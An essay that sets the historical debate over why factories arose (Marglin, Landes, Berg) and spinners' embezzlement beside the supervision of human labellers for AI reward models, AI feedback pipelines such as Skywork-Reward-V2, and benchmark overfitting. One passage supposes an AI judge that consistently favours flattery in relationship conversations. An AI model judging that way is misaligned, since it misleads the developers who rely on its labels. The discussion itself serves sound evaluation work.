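The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves developed in the 1760s, let one person spin many threads at once. In 1769, Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, which spun cotton with rollers.

### Marglin's argument

In 1974 the economist Stephen Marglin argued that employers built factories to control their workers, not because factories had better machines. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg, 1988) weighs this argument against a reply by the historian David Landes.

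Marglin's first premise is that a factory can be more profitable without being more efficient, that is, without getting more output from the same labour and materials. Suppose a spinner keeps an ounce from each pound of wool until her employer moves her into a workshop, where she can't do so. He now gets sixteen ounces of yarn instead of fifteen, but only because she has lost her ounce. If an overseer also makes her work longer, the employer gets more yarn from more labour. He is better off in both cases, so the success of factories does not prove that they had better technology.

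Marglin then argues that home workers had too much control for their employers' liking. They decided how long to work, and as wages rose they took some of the gain as free time. They could also steal the employer's materials, which they kept at home, and growing trade probably made stolen wool easier to sell. Parliament required woollen workers to return their work within twenty-one days from 1749, and within eight from 1777, but the law was a poor remedy because it had to be enforced across a wide area and local magistrates did not always share the manufacturers' concerns.

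The best evidence for Marglin's argument comes from workshops without new machines. Benjamin Gott, a large woollen manufacturer in Yorkshire, ran spinning and weaving rooms without power for a quarter of a century. Cotton masters put handlooms in sheds, usually a few dozen at most but occasionally 150 or more, and there is no sign that these looms differed from those in cottages. Weavers earned more in the sheds than at home for the same work. An employer would hardly have paid higher wages and the cost of a building unless he gained from supervision.

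Marglin also points to an earlier failure. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul developed roller spinning some thirty years before Arkwright's patent, but a Northampton mill that used their machines in 1743 seldom had enough workers to run all five. The manager hung handkerchiefs over the machines as prizes for the girls who spun most. Marglin blames the failure of these ventures mainly on problems with labour discipline. This is plausible, but historians disagree about how much Arkwright improved the machine.

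A patent holder could detect copies more easily in a few factories than in thousands of cottages, so later inventors had a reason to design for factories. In Marglin's view, the superiority of factory machines was therefore partly a result of the factory system, which makes it a poor explanation of how the system began.

### Landes's reply

Landes accepts that employers wanted more control but doubts that this was enough to move work into factories. Putting-out was cheap, and Landes thinks only powered machines saved enough money to compete with it. The machines were so productive that mills could have paid whatever wages it took to attract workers.

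The dates partly support Landes. Worsted manufacturers complained of spinners' frauds from the early seventeenth century but continued to put out wool until the end of the eighteenth. A manufacturer could have put fifty spinning wheels in a barn in 1650 if supervision alone had been worth its cost. Marglin can answer that fraud grew worse as trade expanded, but the complaints are too unreliable to show this.

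Early French cotton mills also suggest that machinery came first. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Away from Home and Back*, report that the productivity of these mills varied widely around 1800. A striking number were very unproductive, and most of these had disappeared by 1840. They conclude that many owners bought machines before anyone knew how to organise a factory, because machine spinning saved so much that even a badly run mill could make money. Industries in which machines saved less moved into factories later. Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of Britain's industrial workers still worked outside factories in 1900.

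Owners also took a long time to learn how to discipline workers. Early mills fined or dismissed people for arriving a few minutes late, talking or eating, and too many left. According to Juhász and colleagues, cotton employers took half a century to switch to paying wages high enough to make the job worth keeping. If owners built factories mainly to gain control, many early ones did not get the control they wanted. But an unproductive mill could still be profitable if it stopped workers from keeping cotton, so productivity figures alone do not refute Marglin.

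Berg finds a weakness on Landes's side too. Arkwright's original water frame was small and had a handle, and a replica in London's Science Museum spins well, so people could have used such machines at home. Berg quotes a historian who suspects that Arkwright prevented this by licensing the frame only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. If so, the frame needed a factory partly because Arkwright wanted to protect his patent. This fits Marglin's point about inventions, although Arkwright would have been worried about copied machines rather than dishonest spinners.

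Gathering workers in one place could also raise productivity without machines or stricter discipline. The economic historian Sokoloff found that American workshops without machinery generally became more productive as they grew, up to about the size of a small factory. This may be because larger workshops divided the work better.

Geraghty (2007), in *The factory system in the British industrial revolution*, treats machinery, supervision and better quality control as complements, meaning that each is worth more to an employer who has the others. The cotton manufacturer Henry Ashworth said that a labourer who put down his spade left eighteen pence worth of capital idle, while a worker who left the mill idled £100,000 worth. An employer with that much machinery had a much stronger reason to make people arrive on time than one who had lent out a pound of wool. Geraghty's account seems more convincing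 than one based on discipline or machines alone, and it is consistent with both Gott's unpowered rooms and the badly run French mills.

### Theft in the factory

Supervision did not end theft. Styles points out that factory workers went on pilfering materials. In his earlier essay, *Embezzlement, industry and the law in England, 1500–1800*, he notes that coal miners took coal and that masters of small workshops particularly suspected their apprentices. The Worsted Acts had created inspectors mainly to catch home spinners, but these inspectors ended up policing mills. Mill owners would have had little use for them if overseers had stopped all the stealing. *Policing the Industrial North of England 1777-1877* (Cox and Godfrey, 2016) examines how the inspectors came to work with the Bradford police in the middle and later nineteenth century.

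This counts against Marglin's claim that factories effectively ended workers' dishonesty, but supervision was probably better at preventing tricks that took time and equipment than at preventing quick thefts. A mill worker could hide a bobbin under a coat, but she could hardly hold yarn over a boiling pot to add weight or wind it on her own undersized reel.

### Why false reeling stopped in cotton

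False reeling of cotton yarn became a serious problem in Lancashire in the mid-eighteenth century, when yarn was scarce and manufacturers were making a growing range of fabrics. According to Styles, the problem quickly disappeared after the 1760s, as jenny- and frame-spun yarn replaced hand-spun yarn.

We can't tell from frame-spun yarn whether supervision or machinery was responsible, because the mills had both. The jenny is more informative because home spinners used it without an overseer. In Lancashire it spread first as a cottage machine with twelve to sixteen spindles. Berg cites a figure of 20,000 jennies in England on the eve of the French Revolution, compared with 200 mills of Arkwright's type. Many of the jennies were in workshops by then, but the early ones were mostly in people's homes. If false reeling declined among home spinners too, supervision cannot be the whole explanation.

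A jenny's owner could still wind short hanks, but the machine may have helped by reducing the number of spinners a manufacturer had to check. If a jenny spun eight times as much as a wheel, a manufacturer who had needed 400 spinners would need only 50, and could check eight times as many hanks from each without measuring more yarn in total. Machines also made yarn plentiful. A manufacturer who could easily buy elsewhere had less reason to tolerate short hanks, as the Norwich weavers found when they began to buy Irish yarn.

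The cotton case therefore suggests that machinery, rather than supervision, cured false reeling. It supports Landes's account of why factories arose less strongly, since some of the machines were in cottages. It's also possible that complaints ended before the cheating did, because manufacturers had plenty of yarn.

Mechanising spinning harmed hand spinners. Berg describes the jenny as devastating for families in declining farming districts, where women and children had spun to add to a poor household's income. In 1780 the writer Ralph Mather complained that one person could run a jenny with one or two hundred spindles. Crowds had already destroyed some of Hargreaves's jennies in the late 1760s and attacked ten factories in 1779.

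### What a supervisor can see

Some labellers already work under supervision in the offices of outsourcing firms. Many AI companies pay these firms more than they would pay a crowdsourcing platform, but that does not show that the labels are better.

An office makes several kinds of cheating harder. A supervisor can check that the person at the desk is the one the vendor hired, so a labeller the vendor has removed can't easily return under another name. The vendor can block chatbots on its computers and keep phones out of the room, so that labellers can't easily use chatbots on their phones or photograph a user's conversation. A supervisor will probably also notice if a labeller has a film playing.

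The supervisor still can't see whether someone is comparing two answers or only looking at them, but can find out more by stopping at a desk now and then and asking about the pair on the screen. A labeller who has just preferred the friendlier answer about how long cooked rice keeps should be able to say how many days it gave. One who can't probably didn't read it closely, although a fluent talker may invent a good reason for a careless choice.

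Whether this is worth the money depends on how much it raises η, the share of pairs that a labeller judges with care. Under the coin-toss model, when opinion is nearly even, the number of labels a developer needs to measure it with a given precision is proportional to

1/η².

If supervision raises η from 0.8 to 0.9, the developer needs about 21 per cent fewer labels and could pay up to 27 per cent more for each one without spending more in total. For a labeller who earns $15 an hour, that leaves about $4 an hour for the supervisor and the office. A supervisor who earned $25 an hour and watched ten people would cost $2.50 an hour per labeller. If η rose only to 0.82, the developer could afford just 75 cents an hour per labeller for supervision and the office. These figures are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones by giving the same pairs to supervised and unsupervised groups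 and comparing their results on repeated pairs.

Labelling lacks some of the other reasons for gathering people in one place. A labeller who takes a break doesn't leave £100,000 worth of machinery idle. Most labellers also judge their pairs separately and have little need to coordinate. Juhász and colleagues compared 17 American industries in February 2020 and found less home working where jobs depended more on coordination, though the relationship is uncertain with so few industries. They also cite a randomised trial in which letting some call centre employees work from home raised productivity. Call centres can count calls, but a labelling vendor that counts only labels might mistake skimming for higher productivity.

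Labellers in an office can discuss their pay, and their employer will find it harder to pretend that they are not working while they wait for tasks. But some people do this work because they have to be at home. Dubal interviewed a widowed mother in Appalachia who could not travel to a city for work, so better supervision in an office there would not help her.

### An AI model as the labeller

A developer can also have an AI model choose between the answers and train the reward model on its choices, which is called AI feedback. The developer gives the judging model the prompt, both answers and a description of what makes a good answer, then records its choice. The judging model does not get tired or hurry to earn more, and the developer can repeat the question or swap the order of the two answers without paying a person again.

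Developers often don't need either kind of judge for sums and computer programs, because software can check the answers. AI companies increasingly train models on such automatic checks, which are more like a reel than a spinner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* points out that such simple rules often cannot capture more complicated human preferences.

Its own method combines people and AI models. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and processed them in two stages. In the first, which covered about a million pairs, human labellers carefully checked a small set. They had to check facts with a search engine and test code by having it run. They could ask an AI assistant for help but had to make the decision themselves.

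The researchers then repeated the following steps eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on labels from AI models and tested it against the human labels.
2. Where it made mistakes or was unsure, they looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data.
3. They had several AI models judge those pairs, after showing them similar examples that people had labelled.
4. They combined the AI models' answers, to reduce the effect of any one model's bias.

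The search concentrated on pairs of answers that the reward model judged wrongly or with little confidence. The researchers decided how many similar pairs to retrieve using p, the probability the model gave to the answer people preferred. They retrieved eight when p was 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, when it was higher. A p of 0.6 therefore led to four more pairs, and a p of 0.9 to one.

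In the second stage nobody checked any labels by hand. The researchers used two reward models, the best one from the first stage and one trained only on human-checked labels, to decide which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep and which to have AI models judge again. They ended up with 26 million pairs.

One of the new reward models, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), averaged 79.3 out of 100 on seven standard tests. The best earlier open model in the comparison averaged 73.8 with 70 billion parameters. On a test of how well the models predict people's preferences, the new model scored 70.6 and the earlier one 64.2. The researchers tested parts of their method separately and found that both the human labels and their use in guiding the AI models mattered.

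The human labels depended partly on AI, though. AI models drafted the guidance for each pair, including what a good answer should contain, and the labellers edited and verified it. Schroeder and colleagues found that people accept most of the suggestions an AI model shows them. The labellers in this project had stricter instructions, but some of what the researchers counted as human judgement may still have begun as an AI model's suggestion.

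Mixed methods have not ended the demand for labellers, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both still using human reviewers in 2026. AI models could nevertheless be producing a very large share of the companies' labels, even while many people work on the rest.

### Checking the machine

A manufacturer could measure a hank of machine-spun yarn on the same reel as a hand-spun one, so he did not have to keep a few hand spinners to tell him whether the machine was working. Much the same is true of a developer who uses an AI model to check sums. But if the developer uses the model to judge which answer people prefer, only people can show whether it is right.

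Checking an AI model's labels may not take many human labels. If the model agrees with careful people on 80 per cent of pairs, a developer needs about 6,100 human labels to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. At three minutes each, this is roughly 307 hours of work. The number is practically the same whether the model has labelled one million pairs or 26 million, so AI feedback can replace most human labels, but developers still need some to check it.

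But an average can hide a serious fault in one subject. An AI model's judgments might match people's on recipes and computer programs but consistently favor flattery in conversations about relationships. To get the same precision for each of twenty subjects, a developer would need about 123,000 labels, and more whenever the AI model or the kinds of questions changed.

Old human labels can also become less useful as a standard. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, consists of fixed pairs of responses with known preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that models whose scores rose from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve on other tests. Sixteen of the top twenty models used the same underlying model or very similar training data. Spinners' practice at measuring yarn doesn't change the length of a yard, but developers who keep choosing whatever scores best on the same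 few thousand pairs may end up with a model that is good mainly at those pairs.

The people whose answers serve as the standard for checking an AI model also have to do the work themselves. If they guess on a fifth of the pairs, a model that agrees with careful people 80 per cent of the time will seem to agree only 74 per cent of the time, and the developer may reject a good model. If they instead copy the answers of a similar AI model on a fifth of the pairs, the apparent agreement rises to 84 per cent, and if they copy on every pair, it reaches 100 per cent. A developer that has replaced most of its labellers with AI feedback therefore has more reason to care how the remaining few reach their answers.

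The labellers' work may also be harder to check. A sensible developer would leave the easy pairs to AI models and send people the doubtful ones, where careful labellers disagree most. Golden questions, which need clear answers, would then stand out from the ordinary work.
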